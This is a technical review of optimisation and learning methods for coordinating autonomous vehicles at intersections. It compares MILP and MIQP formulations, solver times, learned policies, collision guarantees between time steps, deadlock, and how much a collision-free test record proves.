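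The policy must keep a safe distance, which depends on the next few seconds, and arrive on time, which depends on the whole approach. Ordinary Q-learning applies one discount factor to both goals. With a factor of 0.9, only about the next ten steps (two seconds here) matter much, and the policy failed to arrive properly. With a factor of 1, it stayed too far behind the vehicle in front and missed its arrival time. Gunarathna and colleagues therefore use both factors in a single network, one for each goal. This method, which they call multi-discount Q-learning, earned a higher total reward than either factor alone.

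The paper describes the resulting trajectories as near-optimal, with a total difference in position of less than 5 metres from the linear program in most cases. This seems to misread the paper's own measure, which divides each vehicle's distance from the intersection by 400 metres, the length of the controlled road, and adds up the differences over all time steps. With steps of 0.2 seconds and trips of 20 to 32 seconds, a total of 5 means that a vehicle's position differs from the linear program's solution by 12 to 20 metres on average.

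The policy took 0.8 milliseconds on average to choose an action. The linear program took 0.65 seconds on average and at most 3.37 seconds, during which a car travelling at 80 km/h covers about 75 metres. The averages differ by a factor of about 800, but the linear program plans the whole trip at once, while the policy has to choose 100 to 160 actions. Over a complete trip whose schedule does not change, the policy therefore needs only about five to eight times less computing time. Its main advantage is that vehicles get each action almost immediately.

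Gunarathna and colleagues then simulated 30 minutes of traffic at a four-way intersection. The table gives the average travel time and, in brackets, the number of vehicles that missed their scheduled entry by more than a second:

| Controller | 530 vehicles | 1,080 vehicles | 1,750 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 77.6 s | 235.7 s | 543.2 s |
| First come, first served | 15.2 s | 131.5 s | 388.6 s |
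| Coordinator with heuristic driving | 15.3 s (65) | 98.1 s (49) | 313.3 s (69) |
| Coordinator with linear program | 13.9 s (1) | 94.9 s (66) | 304.4 s (51) |
| Coordinator with learned driving | 13.7 s (0) | 92.8 s (0) | 302.6 s (0) |

Driving 400 metres at the speed limit takes 18 seconds, so the lowest times cannot be travel times as the paper defines them and may be delays instead. If all the figures use the same measure, the ranking still holds. The learned policy and the linear program differ by less than 2.5% at every traffic level, while in the heaviest traffic the coordinator's crossing order saves about 22% compared with first come, first served. The crossing order therefore matters much more than how precisely each vehicle drives.

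The learned policy's clearest advantage is that no vehicle missed its slot, compared with 66 of 1,080 under the linear program. Missing a slot could put a vehicle in the path of cross traffic. Gunarathna and colleagues explain that the simulated vehicles drifted from the linear program's plans, while the policy had trained in the same simulator and could correct their course at every step. Some of this benefit comes from frequent correction, which does not require learning, so a conventional controller that kept vehicles on the linear program's trajectories might also have reduced missed slots. The study did not count collisions, so it is unclear how many of the 66 vehicles would have crashed.

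### Comparisons from 2025

More recent work does not always measure how far its schedules are from the optimum. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for System-wide Urban Traffic Optimization* (Shi, 2025) uses a neural network and tree search to schedule groups of vehicles at each intersection. In tests at a single intersection, all of its schedules had shorter crossing times than first in, first out, in both light and heavy traffic. However, first in, first out is a weak standard in heavy traffic, as the table above shows, so a controller can beat it by a wide margin and still be far from the best schedule.

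*Combining Graph Attention Networks and Distributed Optimization for Multi-Robot Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2025) uses a solver as the reference, but for robots moving among obstacles rather than vehicles at an intersection. Its neural network learns from Gurobi's solutions to predict the binary variables that determine how each robot avoids obstacles and other robots. The predictions were right 96% of the time for obstacles and 93% for other robots.

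High accuracy on single decisions does not guarantee a workable plan. If errors were independent, ten decisions, each with 93% accuracy, would all be right only 48% of the time. Some errors are harmless because a different choice can also lead to a safe plan, but others leave the remaining program with no solution. The method then uses the plan that violates the constraints least, so the robots may come closer together than the original program allows.

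## Whether the combinatorial cost can be avoided

The solver that Mirzaei and Givargis stopped after 68 hours had thousands of binary variables to set. The number of variables depends partly on the traffic problem and partly on how the designer formulates it as an optimisation problem.

### Counting the binary variables

With four binaries for each pair of vehicles and two for each vehicle, the 2017 MIQP for n vehicles has

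4·n(n − 1)/2 + 2n = 2n²

binaries per step. Each vehicle also has a row number and a column number at every step:

| Vehicles | Binaries per step | Binaries over 200 steps | Row and column numbers over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 6 | 72 | 14,400 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 200 | 40,000 | 4,000 |

Doubling the number of vehicles quadruples the number of binaries. Halving the time step doubles the number of binaries, even though the traffic is the same. Many of these binaries represent the same decision. If two vehicles have fixed routes that cross once, the only choice between them is which goes first, but the program uses 800 binaries to represent it.

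The number of binaries is not the only factor in computing effort, although Earl and D'Andrea conclude in *Multi-vehicle Cooperative Control Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* that it matters most. They planned the movements of robots defending a zone against attackers, and solved hundreds of random examples. With three defenders and four attackers, the solver finished half of the problems within 3.5 seconds when the objective counted only the attackers that got through. Adding a small penalty on the defenders' control effort raised this time to 78 seconds, even though the penalty adds no binaries. Without the penalty, the solver could stop as soon as it had a plan that let through the fewest attackers, but with it, the solver had to keep comparing plans that were equally good at stopping attackers.

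### Why branch and bound gets little help

Branch and bound can discard many branches only if the relaxation is reasonably close to the real problem, but the relaxation in the 2017 program does not account for collisions.

If the four separation binaries can take fractional values, setting each of them to 1/4 satisfies the requirement that e + w + n + s ≥ 1. Mirzaei and Givargis say only that M is large, so suppose it is 10. With R = 0.02, the condition that A is east of B becomes

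Δx ≥ 0.04 × 1/4 − 10 × 3/4 = −7.49

In a zone one unit wide, this is always true. The other three conditions are equally loose, so both vehicles can be in the same place.

A smaller M does not solve the problem. M = 1 is the smallest value that works in a zone of this size, and it changes the limit only to −0.74. To stop the relaxation from allowing complete overlap, M would have to be below 2R/3, or about 0.013. The constraints would then no longer switch off properly and would forbid safe positions. No other linear constraint on the pair's positions at that step would help, because a relaxation that allows two positions also allows every position between them. For example, A may be 0.04 east or west of B, and halfway between these positions the vehicles coincide.

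The street constraints disappear in the same way. If the streets are 0.5 apart, a vehicle at (0.3, 0.2) is inside a city block, but it satisfies the relaxed street condition with a column number of 0.6. In the relaxed problem, every vehicle can therefore drive straight to its destination, through buildings and other vehicles. The bound is the objective value for these trips. Realistic plans are usually much worse than this bound, so the solver can use it to discard only a few branches.

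Branching improves the bound slowly. If the solver sets e to 0 at one step, the other three binaries can each be 1/3, and the vehicles can still overlap. If it sets e to 1, it separates the pair only at that step. Two vehicles approaching head-on at top speed get 0.016 closer per step, so they can overlap again in the relaxation three steps later. The solver may have to fix binaries at many neighbouring steps before the bound reflects that one vehicle must wait.

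A weak relaxation also makes it harder to find any plan. Solvers often look for a first plan by rounding the relaxed solution, but rounding helps little when that solution has vehicles driving through city blocks. This may be why the solver never found a plan for the large grid.

### Job-shop scheduling and NP-hardness

A better formulation can make the problem much smaller, but part of the difficulty remains. Choosing a crossing order is a form of job-shop scheduling, with vehicles as the jobs and conflict areas as the machines. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of job-shop scheduling in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-hard, which means that such an algorithm would also give a similarly fast one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

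*Coordinating Multiple Robots with Kinodynamic Constraints Along Specified Paths* (Peng and Akella, 2005) applies this result to robots that follow fixed paths. Even if the robots can start and stop instantly, finding the schedule that finishes soonest is a job-shop problem, and therefore NP-hard.

Ahn and Del Vecchio (2015), in *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling*, make a similar connection for safety. They prove that all the vehicles can get through from their current states without a collision exactly when a certain job-shop problem has a solution. In a factory, each job usually takes a fixed time on each machine, but the time a vehicle spends in a conflict area depends on when it enters and when it has to reach the next one. Standard scheduling algorithms therefore do not apply directly, so they turn the problem into a MILP.

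NP-hardness describes how computing time grows in the worst cases. It does not determine how long the computation takes for a typical intersection, or how many vehicles a controller can handle in the time available. Ahn and Del Vecchio designed their program for a supervisor that lets people drive, takes over only when it must, and has to answer the safety question every 100 milliseconds. They tested it on an intersection with 20 lanes and 48 conflict areas, which they designed to be more complicated than any of the 20 most crash-prone intersections in Massachusetts. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of vehicles, but an ordinary desktop computer could still handle about 25 vehicles within 100 milliseconds.

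This result depends on several simplifications. The program looks for any safe schedule, not the best one, and assumes that vehicles can change speed instantly. It also ignores rear-end collisions. Accounting for them might not add much computing time, because vehicles in the same lane cannot overtake, which rules out most crossing orders.

Computing time can grow quickly even in typical cases. In Earl and D'Andrea's random examples, the median computing time grew exponentially with the number of attackers. For an intersection controller, this growth matters in practice only if computing time becomes too long before the road is full.

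### Entry times in place of time steps

If each vehicle has a fixed path, the program no longer needs to describe its position at every step. It can use the times at which the vehicle enters and leaves each conflict area. Each pair that shares a conflict area then needs one binary δ, which is 1 if A goes first and 0 if B does:

B's entry time ≥ A's exit time − M(1 − δ)

A's entry time ≥ B's exit time − M·δ

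Ten vehicles that share one conflict area need 45 binary variables, however long the plan lasts. If every pair shares four conflict areas, they need 180, compared with 40,000 in the time-stepped program. The relaxation of a single constraint is still weak, but fixing δ settles the whole encounter rather than one hundredth of a second of it.

Finding a first plan is also easy. Peng and Akella point out that the robots can go one at a time, provided none blocks another at its starting point or destination. A solver can start from this slow but safe schedule and improve it.

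Treating time as a variable makes the equations of motion harder to handle. In a time-stepped program, the step length is constant, so speed multiplied by time is linear in speed. When time is also a variable, the same expression is a product of two variables. With limits on acceleration, the scheduling problem becomes a mixed-integer nonlinear program (MINLP).

Peng and Akella avoid this problem by solving two MILPs. One lets the robots change speed instantly, so real robots could not beat its finishing time. The other requires each robot to enter and leave every shared area at the highest speed it can reach there, which gives a schedule that the robots can follow, though perhaps not the fastest. In their experiments, which included groups of 12 robots, the two finishing times were the same in almost every case and never differed by more than 8.84%.

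The two bounds are certain to agree if every section of path is long enough for a robot to stop and return to full speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake and accelerate at 3 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to do this. Most conflict areas are much shorter, so the bounds may not agree for cars at an intersection. *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2016) also uses one MILP for a lower bound and another for an upper bound, so that it can include realistic acceleration in the job-shop approach.

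### Adding constraints only where vehicles would collide

Fixed paths can help even if the program keeps its time steps. Gun, Hill and Vujanic (2018), in *Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Optimisation On Road Networks*, plan the movements of haul trucks in open-pit mines. Their full program has four binaries at every step for each pair of trucks whose paths cross at a junction. They avoid most of these binaries by building the program in stages:

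1. The solver plans the trips without any collision constraints, so every truck drives as fast as it can.
2. The algorithm finds each pair of trucks that would be in a junction at the same time.
3. For each of these pairs, it adds collision constraints that cover the steps from the first truck's entry to the second truck's exit.
4. The solver plans the trips again, and the process repeats until no collisions remain.

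The final plan is also optimal for the full program, because it already satisfies the missing constraints and adding them cannot improve the optimum. Usually only one extra round is needed. The idea comes from Earl and D'Andrea, whose version adds a constraint at a single moment during each collision, so it can take more rounds.

Gun and colleagues tested the method on square grids of junctions 100 metres apart. They compared it with the full program and with a heuristic that goes through the collisions in order of time and makes the truck that arrives second wait. The table gives the computing times in seconds:

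| Grid | All collision constraints | Constraints only where needed | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 9.9 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 4 by 4 | 59 | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| 6 by 6 | More than 60 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 by 10 | More than 60 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

On the 4-by-4 grid, adding constraints only where needed made the solver about 50 times faster. These grids are difficult for branch and bound because the trucks reach each junction at the same moment. Both crossing orders are then equally good, so the solver usually has to explore both.

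Gun and colleagues also simulated 38 trucks on the road network of a real mine, with 24 collisions to resolve. The staged method found the optimal plan in 6.2 seconds, with a total delay of 21.8 seconds. The heuristic took 1.1 seconds and caused 27.3 seconds of delay. A simple rule that imitates how trucks currently give way caused 46.6 seconds of delay.

A small example shows where the heuristic loses time. One truck crosses the paths of three others and reaches each junction just before them. The heuristic lets it continue and holds up the other three, for a total delay of 10.9 seconds. The exact program slows down the single truck, for a delay of 4 seconds.

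The choice of objective also affects computing time. On small grids, Gun and colleagues replaced arrival times, which need extra binary variables, with the sum of the trucks' distances from their destinations. This cut computing time by at least three quarters, but it discourages trucks from slowing down early, even when doing so would help other trucks. The 2017 MIQP already uses an objective of this type, so binary arrival-time variables cannot explain its computing time.

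The staged method works best when few vehicles conflict. In one test with 24 trucks on the mine network, only two pairs would have collided. At a busy city intersection, a large share of the vehicles on crossing lanes would conflict, and the algorithm would have to add many of the constraints back. Gun and colleagues leave denser traffic and collisions between trucks that share a stretch of road to future work.

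Another way to keep the program small is to include only vehicles close to the intersection. Ghori, Adil and Feron (2024), in *Early Versus Late Traffic Management For Autonomous Agents*, simulated two streams of vehicles crossing at right angles. Their MILP plans six seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, and Gurobi solves it again as the vehicles advance. Extending the controlled radius from 25 to 120 metres cut the average delay by up to 12.5%. Extending it further brought no more benefit but kept increasing the computing time. At the simulated traffic level of about two vehicles per second and top speed of 15 metres per second, the smaller area contains about seven vehicles and the larger one about 32.

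### Planning one vehicle at a time against a group

*Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations* (Akbari and Thunberg, 2025) uses no binary variables. Its method is easiest to picture for two vehicles on fixed paths, using a chart with vehicle A's position on the horizontal axis and vehicle B's on the vertical axis. Each conflict area becomes a rectangle containing every combination of positions in which both vehicles are inside the area. A plan is a line from the bottom left corner, where both vehicles start, to the top right corner, where both have finished. Vehicle A goes through a conflict area first if the line passes below its rectangle, and B goes first if the line passes above it.

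The shortest line around a set of rectangles bends only at their corners, so a computer can find it by searching a small network of corner points. The method then treats A and B as a single vehicle, whose position is the distance travelled along this line, and plans vehicle C against it on a new chart. For N vehicles, it solves N − 1 of these two-dimensional problems. If there are r conflict areas in total, the computing time grows at most in proportion to N·r².

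Akbari and Thunberg prove that the resulting plan has no collisions. But the method never reconsiders whether A or B should go first after adding C, so the plan may not be optimal. The plan also depends on the order in which vehicles are added. For eight vehicles, checking all 20,160 different results took about ten minutes. In five seconds, the method could try about 170 random orders, and the best of these was usually close to the best overall.

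They judged these plans by comparing the length of the line with that of a straight line that ignores collisions. For eight vehicles on seven paths, the best plan was only 1.2% longer. For six vehicles on two shared paths, it was 11% longer, but the straight line is a poor benchmark there because the vehicles have to avoid each other all along their paths.

Akbari and Thunberg then compared the method with a scheduling MILP for 20 vehicles. They adapted both the MILP and the intersection layout from *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs, in which their method added the vehicles in a random order each time:

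| Method | Computing time | Time until all vehicles have crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling MILP, solved by Gurobi | 1.93 s | 288 s |
| Akbari and Thunberg's method | 0.047 s | 136 s |

Their method was 41 times faster, even though they wrote it in unoptimised Python. The difference matters because a car at 50 km/h covers about 27 metres in 1.93 seconds.

The shorter crossing time is weaker evidence about the value of exact optimisation. If a solver has found the optimum, no other plan that meets the same constraints can do better on the same objective, so a plan with less than half the crossing time means that the two methods were not solving the same problem. Akbari and Thunberg explain that the MILP treats each section of overlapping conflict areas as a separate machine that vehicles must use in turn, so vehicles sometimes wait when there is enough room to go. Their method merges these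 sections into a single obstacle and finds a way round it. An exact program that described the conflicts in the same way as their method should produce a plan at least as good, but they did not test one, so it is unclear how long it would take to solve.

Their formulation also has all the vehicles reach the ends of their paths at the same time. This suits clearing a fixed group from an intersection. But in continuous traffic, a vehicle that could leave early should do so, and average delay would be a better measure than the last vehicle's finishing time.

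Decomposition is also possible if the intersection keeps its traffic lights. *Optimization-based Coordination of Traffic Lights and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (Dabiri, Önür and colleagues, 2026) starts with an MINLP that covers both the lights and the vehicles. It splits this into an upper problem, which sets the green times for eight traffic movements, and a lower problem for each movement, which computes the vehicles' trajectories. Vehicles then cross in groups, so the controller need not choose an order for every pair. A continuous optimisation method can adjust the green times.

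### How much of the 2017 failure was due to the encoding

These results suggest that the way Mirzaei and Givargis wrote their program accounts for much of its failure. In 68 hours, their solver found no plan for what was probably about six vehicles. With fixed paths, solvers have since found, within seconds, optimal plans for 20 vehicles at one intersection and 38 trucks on a road network. The comparison is rough, because the problems differ and computers and solvers improved in the meantime. The grid tests by Gun and colleagues are better evidence, because they used the same computer, solver and traffic problems throughout. Changing which constraints the program included cut the computing time from 59 seconds to 1.2.

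With fixed routes, the large grid might have been manageable. Even if every pair of the six vehicles met at three junctions, a scheduling program would need only 45 binaries to decide which vehicle goes first, instead of 14,400. Mirzaei and Givargis could also have kept the free movement and added separation constraints only where vehicles would collide. This might take many rounds of solving, because a vehicle that can move freely may avoid one collision by causing another a few steps later. The program would still need 2,400 binaries and 2,400 whole-number variables for the streets, unless those constraints were added in stages too. Nobody appears to have tried either approach on their grid.

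Part of the difficulty comes from the task itself, because the vehicles choose their own routes. Peng and Akella cite a proof that planning the motion of several objects without fixed paths is PSPACE-hard, even in a simplified two-dimensional case. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-hard ones, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

A controller with fixed routes can resolve a conflict only by changing when the vehicles arrive. Mirzaei and Givargis wanted a vehicle to be able to take another street instead. A grid of 4 by 4 junctions has 20 shortest routes between opposite corners, so six vehicles making such trips have 64 million combinations of routes. A scheduling program that also chose the routes would have to consider up to 6,000 pairs of routes that might conflict. Limiting each vehicle to three candidate routes would reduce this to 135 pairs. Tzortzoglou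 and colleagues instead choose the routes in a separate upper layer, which has only estimates of the delays that each choice will cause.

Fixed paths also rule out changing lanes or steering around a stopped car. Dabiri and colleagues accept this restriction near the intersection because vehicles can complete their lane changes further upstream. That is reasonable on a long approach road, but on the short blocks that Mirzaei and Givargis had in mind, a vehicle may have little room to change lanes between junctions.

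Real vehicles also do not follow their paths exactly. When Akbari and Thunberg simulated the 20 vehicles with realistic steering, they gave each conflict area a radius of 10 metres to allow for vehicle size and deviations from the path. At the simulated top speed of 3 metres per second, a vehicle takes almost seven seconds to drive straight through one, and vehicles on crossing paths have to wait until it has left.

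## What each safety guarantee covers

Akbari and Thunberg enlarged their conflict areas because vehicles stray from their paths, so a plan with no collisions in the model could still cause one on the road. When researchers call an intersection controller safe, they may mean that its plan has no collisions in the model, that it will find safe commands at every later step, or that few collisions happened in tests. These claims depend on different assumptions:

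| Claim | Example | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A plan has no collisions in the model | The MIQP of Mirzaei and Givargis | The constraints are correct, vehicles follow the plan exactly, and they do not collide between time steps |
| The controller keeps the system safe at every later step | The crossing-order method of Hoysal G and Tallapragada | The model is accurate, vehicles start in a safe state, and all of them cooperate |
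| Few collisions happened in tests | The learned policy of Lifshits and colleagues | The test runs are independent and resemble the traffic that the controller will meet |

Brunke and colleagues place hard constraints at the top level of their safety scale. They define a hard constraint for every time step up to a final step N, so even this level does not cover what happens between steps or after step N.

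### Collisions between time steps

The 2017 MIQP checks separation only at its time steps, so two vehicles can drive through each other between steps without breaking a constraint. Suppose vehicles A and B drive towards each other at the top speed of 0.8 units per second. At one step, A is 0.04 units west of B, the smallest gap the program allows. At the next, A is 0.04 units east of B, which the program also allows. The vehicles have moved 0.08 units relative to each other, which takes 0.08/1.6 = 0.05 seconds at their combined speed of 1.6 units per second.

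Mirzaei and Givargis use steps of 10 milliseconds. Vehicles approach each other by only 0.016 in each step, so they cannot pass through each other between one step and the next. Steps of 50 milliseconds would cut the program's binary variables for six vehicles from 14,400 to 2,880, but with steps that long or longer, the program does not rule out a head-on collision.

Vehicles crossing at right angles can clip each other at shorter time steps than this. A moves diagonally relative to B, so it may cut across a corner of the square it has to avoid. A small cut is harmless because the corners lie outside the safety circle, but at top speed the vehicles' circles can overlap once the step is longer than about 29 milliseconds.

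The critical step is longer for real cars because they are larger relative to their speed. If two cars approach head-on, each with a safe radius of 2 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, they can swap places between checks when the step reaches 0.4 seconds.

Optimisation makes such collisions more likely, because a solver looks for the plan with the lowest objective value, and driving through an obstacle often gives a lower value than going round it. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (2024) gives an example with moving obstacles. A planner that checked its constraints only at the time steps reached a final objective value of 5.06, compared with 47.91 when the constraints applied throughout, but its trajectory broke an acceleration limit between the steps.

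### Closing the gap between steps

The simplest remedy is to combine short steps with a wider margin. Schouwenaars enlarges every obstacle by v·Δt/√2, where v is the top speed and Δt is the step length. The enlarged obstacle is at least 1.4 steps of travel wide, so a vehicle can't cross even a very thin one within a single step. For two vehicles approaching each other at 1.6, the formula adds 0.011 to the required gap of 0.04 with 10-millisecond steps. With 50-millisecond steps it adds 0.057, which more than doubles the gap. Shorter steps therefore waste less road space but require more binary variables.

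Another remedy needs no extra binary variables. If the program uses the condition "A is north of B" at one step, it requires the same condition to hold at the next step. A is then far enough north at both ends of the step, and therefore throughout it if the vehicles move at constant velocity. If a vehicle instead accelerates at a constant rate a, its position differs from constant-velocity motion between the same endpoints by at most a·Δt²/8. For a car braking at 8 metres per second squared with steps of 0.1 seconds, that is one centimetre.

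The drawback is that a vehicle moving from one side of an obstacle to another must first reach a position where both conditions hold, which may take an extra step. *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning* (Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira, 2025) compares this method with two less restrictive ones. Both require only that some point on the line between two successive positions satisfies the old condition and the new one. The path up to that point is then safe under the old condition, and the rest is safe under the new one. One method tries five fixed points on the line, while the other lets the solver choose the point.

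They tested the methods on 400 random problems, each with one small vehicle and four to six obstacles. The cost combines travel time with a small penalty on acceleration:

| Method | Mean cost | Mean computing time | Longest computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same condition at both steps | 5.32 | 2.6 s | 32 s |
| Five fixed points | 4.59 | 14.8 s | 483 s |
| Point chosen by the solver | 4.44 | 18.9 s | 277 s |

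Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira conclude that only the first method is fast enough for a controller that keeps replanning. Even that method would be too slow for an intersection controller that sends commands every 100 milliseconds, although that controller would solve a different program from theirs.

They leave collisions between vehicles to future work. The first two methods should also work for these collisions if the designer applies them to one vehicle's position relative to the other. The third relies on a short list of permitted headings, but the relative motion of two vehicles can point in many more directions.

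For fixed obstacles, the convex regions described in *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* also prevent collisions between time steps if the program assigns whole trajectory segments to them, but exact solutions are practical only for small cases. The method in *Successive Convexification* instead enforces the constraints along the whole trajectory, to within a small tolerance. With a suitable setting, violations stayed below 1%. Scheduling programs that use entry and exit times have no gaps between time steps at conflict areas, because they treat time as continuous.

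### When the horizon ends or the solver is late

A plan's constraints apply only within its horizon, the limited stretch of time it covers. The 2017 MIQP requires each vehicle to be at its destination at the last step but does not limit its speed there. Two vehicles could therefore end the plan at top speed, one step away from a collision.

This matters little if the trip is over. But Mirzaei and Givargis suggest replanning repeatedly over a moving horizon so that the controller can handle vehicles that enter the zone or change destination. The vehicles then carry out only the start of each plan, and a plan that is safe now may leave them in a position from which no safe plan exists.

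Schouwenaars simulated several aircraft that start on a circle and have to reach the opposite side. In one simulation, he reduced the number of steps that counted towards the objective but left the collision constraints unchanged. The aircraft flew so close together near the centre that they could no longer turn away in time, which made the program infeasible.

A late solution from the solver causes a similar problem. The vehicles keep moving during the computation, so Schouwenaars starts each new plan from the position and speed predicted for the end of the current step. If the solver has not found a new plan by then, the controller can continue with the old one, but that plan eventually runs out.

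His solution to both problems is a general form of the rule that kept his simulated aircraft out of a dead end. Every plan must end in a state that the vehicle can maintain indefinitely, such as a circle for an aeroplane or a stop for a ground vehicle. The proof builds the next plan from the current one:

1. Take the current plan and remove the first step, which the vehicle has just carried out.
2. Add one more step of standing still at the end.
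3. The result satisfies every constraint, so the next program has at least one solution before the solver even starts.

If the solver misses its deadline, the controller uses this backup plan, which ends in a stop. Otherwise, the solver can start from the plan and try to improve it. Hoysal G and Tallapragada prove this same recursive feasibility for robots that can stop before the intersection.

The proof assumes that vehicles follow their plans exactly and that no new obstacles appear in the area they have to cross. Limits on speed and acceleration must also be at least as strict later in the plan as earlier. Otherwise, a speed that is acceptable at the fifth step of one plan could be too high when that step becomes the fourth step of the next.

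A central intersection controller could apply this by requiring every vehicle's speed to be zero at the last step. That adds no binary variables, and vehicles that stop far enough apart will stay that way, but the horizon must be long enough for them to stop. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 1.25 seconds to stop from 10 metres per second, so a one-second horizon would limit it to about 8 metres per second. Newly arriving vehicles are not in the old plan, so the controller should admit each one only if it has a safe way to stop.

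Safety filters can also reach states where no safe command is available. Some then relax the safety condition and penalise violations. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* describes this as hard safety while the filter's optimisation problem is feasible and soft safety when it is not. The guarantee therefore does not hold when the vehicle is in most danger.

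### Backup plans for vehicles that do not share their intentions

With a central program, one computer has every vehicle's plan. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (Studt and Schildbach, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for vehicles that can observe each other's positions and speeds but do not exchange plans.

Each vehicle computes two plans at once. One takes it towards its destination, and the other is a backup that brings it to rest inside a disc reserved for it. Both plans start with the same command, so the vehicle can still switch to the backup after carrying out that command. Vehicles following their backups cannot collide as long as no two discs overlap.

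After each step, every vehicle calculates a new disc from its new position and speed. If none of the new discs overlap, all the vehicles adopt them. Otherwise, a vehicle keeps its old disc if the new one would overlap another vehicle's old or new disc. Every vehicle has these rules, so it can calculate the others' discs itself.

The proof rules out collisions at every time step. The discs also help between steps, because a vehicle that moves in a straight line between two points in its disc never leaves the disc. But Studt and Schildbach assume a perfect model of how vehicles move, exact measurements of every vehicle's state, and a common clock. A vehicle that joins later has no record of the old discs, so it has to wait for a step in which all the others have just adopted new discs.

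Discs suit open spaces better than streets. A car with a radius of 2 metres and a stopping distance of 6.25 metres needs a disc about 10 metres across. If two such cars passed each other in neighbouring lanes, their discs would overlap. Studt and Schildbach note that other shapes are possible if they meet the same conditions.

### The 2017 stopping rule

The stopping rule of Mirzaei and Givargis stands in for an emergency system in each vehicle. Whether a real system could match the rule depends on the vehicle's braking distance.

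A vehicle with speed v and maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. With the 2017 settings, this is

0.8²/(2 × 30) = 0.0107

or about half the safe radius of 0.02. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs

10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres

which is about three times a safe radius of 2 metres. To stop within the same fraction of its radius as the simulated vehicles, the car would have to brake at 47 metres per second squared, nearly five times the acceleration of gravity.

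The rule also requires harder braking than the simulator allows. Cutting a vehicle's speed from 0.8 to zero in a single 10-millisecond step takes a deceleration of 80, but the limit is 30. Suppose two vehicles heading straight at each other at 0.8 brake at 30 when the rule applies, which is when their centres are between 0.024 and 0.04 apart. They need 0.021 in total to stop, even ignoring the delay from time steps, so they would end up between 0.003 and 0.019 apart, less than half the required gap.

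The push has no physical counterpart, and it may not resolve every conflict even in the simulator. The algorithm separates vehicles only once per step, so pushing one vehicle away from a second could move it into a third.

A realistic emergency system would have to act much earlier. Two cars approaching each other at 10 metres per second need 12.5 metres to stop, so to keep their centres 4 metres apart, the system must start braking when the centres are at least 16.5 metres apart. At that distance, it would often brake cars that were going to pass each other safely. Training included no such interventions, so the policy's travel times might be much longer with a real system than with the simulated one. Mirzaei and Givargis would need to retrain and retest the policy with realistic braking.

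### Deadlock

A proof of safety does not show that vehicles will arrive, because a controller that never lets a vehicle move also causes no collisions. Computer scientists use the term liveness for the property that a system eventually reaches a desired state. Huang and colleagues' scheduling rules prevent deadlocks, which are failures of liveness. Schouwenaars says that his method guarantees a mission's safety but not its completion, and Studt and Schildbach say that their guarantee does not rule out deadlock.

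The 2017 MIQP rules out plans in which vehicles stand still indefinitely, because it requires every vehicle to be at its destination at the last step. A controller that replans over a short horizon can't normally impose this condition, since the destination may be too far away to reach within the horizon. If the designer requires vehicles to be able to stop instead, standing still becomes an acceptable plan, and only the objective favours movement.

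*Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes a coordination algorithm that avoids deadlock both inside the intersection and before vehicles enter it. The second kind can occur when a vehicle has permission to cross but the one in front of it in the same lane does not. The vehicle behind can't get past, and the vehicle in front can't get permission because its route conflicts with the one already confirmed for the vehicle behind.

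In a street grid, deadlock can spread around a whole block. If all four streets around it are full and every leading vehicle wants to turn into the next street, none of them can move. *Rules of the Road* (2020) presents a method that gives priority to the vehicle that has waited longest, but it proves liveness only for sparse traffic, in which the smallest loop of road never fills up. A zone controller of the kind Mirzaei and Givargis propose could keep traffic this sparse by limiting how many vehicles enter.

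A protocol that avoids deadlock in theory can still deadlock in operation. *A-DRIVE* (2022) attributes some deadlocks to faults in control, communication, positioning or clocks, which can leave a vehicle stopped beyond the line where it should have waited. Others occur on long single-track sections, where vehicles may not detect each other until they are face to face. At least one vehicle then has to reverse to give way, which is impossible under controllers that only let vehicles move forward along fixed paths.

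### How much a clean test record proves

If a controller's safety hasn't been proven, the evidence for it comes from tests. This applies to most learned policies without a filter, including those that Xu and Alrifaee trained with a CBF reward. If the tests produced no collisions, we can calculate how high the true collision rate could still be.

Let p be the probability of a collision in one test run. The probability that N independent runs all pass without a collision is (1 − p)^N. If p is so high that this probability is below 5%, a clean record would be very surprising. The highest rate that remains plausible therefore satisfies

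(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N·ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

This is the rule of three, which gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use it when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no harmful events does not show that a treatment is harmless. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that other confidence levels are possible. For 99%, the limit is about 4.6/N.

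Showing that collisions happen less than once in a million crossings requires three million crossings without a collision. At an intersection used by 20,000 vehicles a day, that is 150 days of traffic. If one collision occurs during the test, the test needs about 4.7 million crossings instead. Retraining changes the policy, so the count must then restart.

A proof can support much stronger claims than a test of practical length, if its assumptions hold. There were no collisions in 60 one-minute simulations of Xu and colleagues' look-ahead filter. Without the proof, these simulations would show only that the probability of a collision is at most about 5% per run.

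The rule assumes independent runs. A thousand vehicles in one simulation do not count as a thousand trials, because they share the same traffic and may all benefit from the same lucky conditions. Choosing the best of several policies can also make a policy look safer than it is. If a designer trains 20 policies, each with a true collision rate of 3%, and tests each one 100 times, there is a 62% chance that at least one has no collisions. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new runs.

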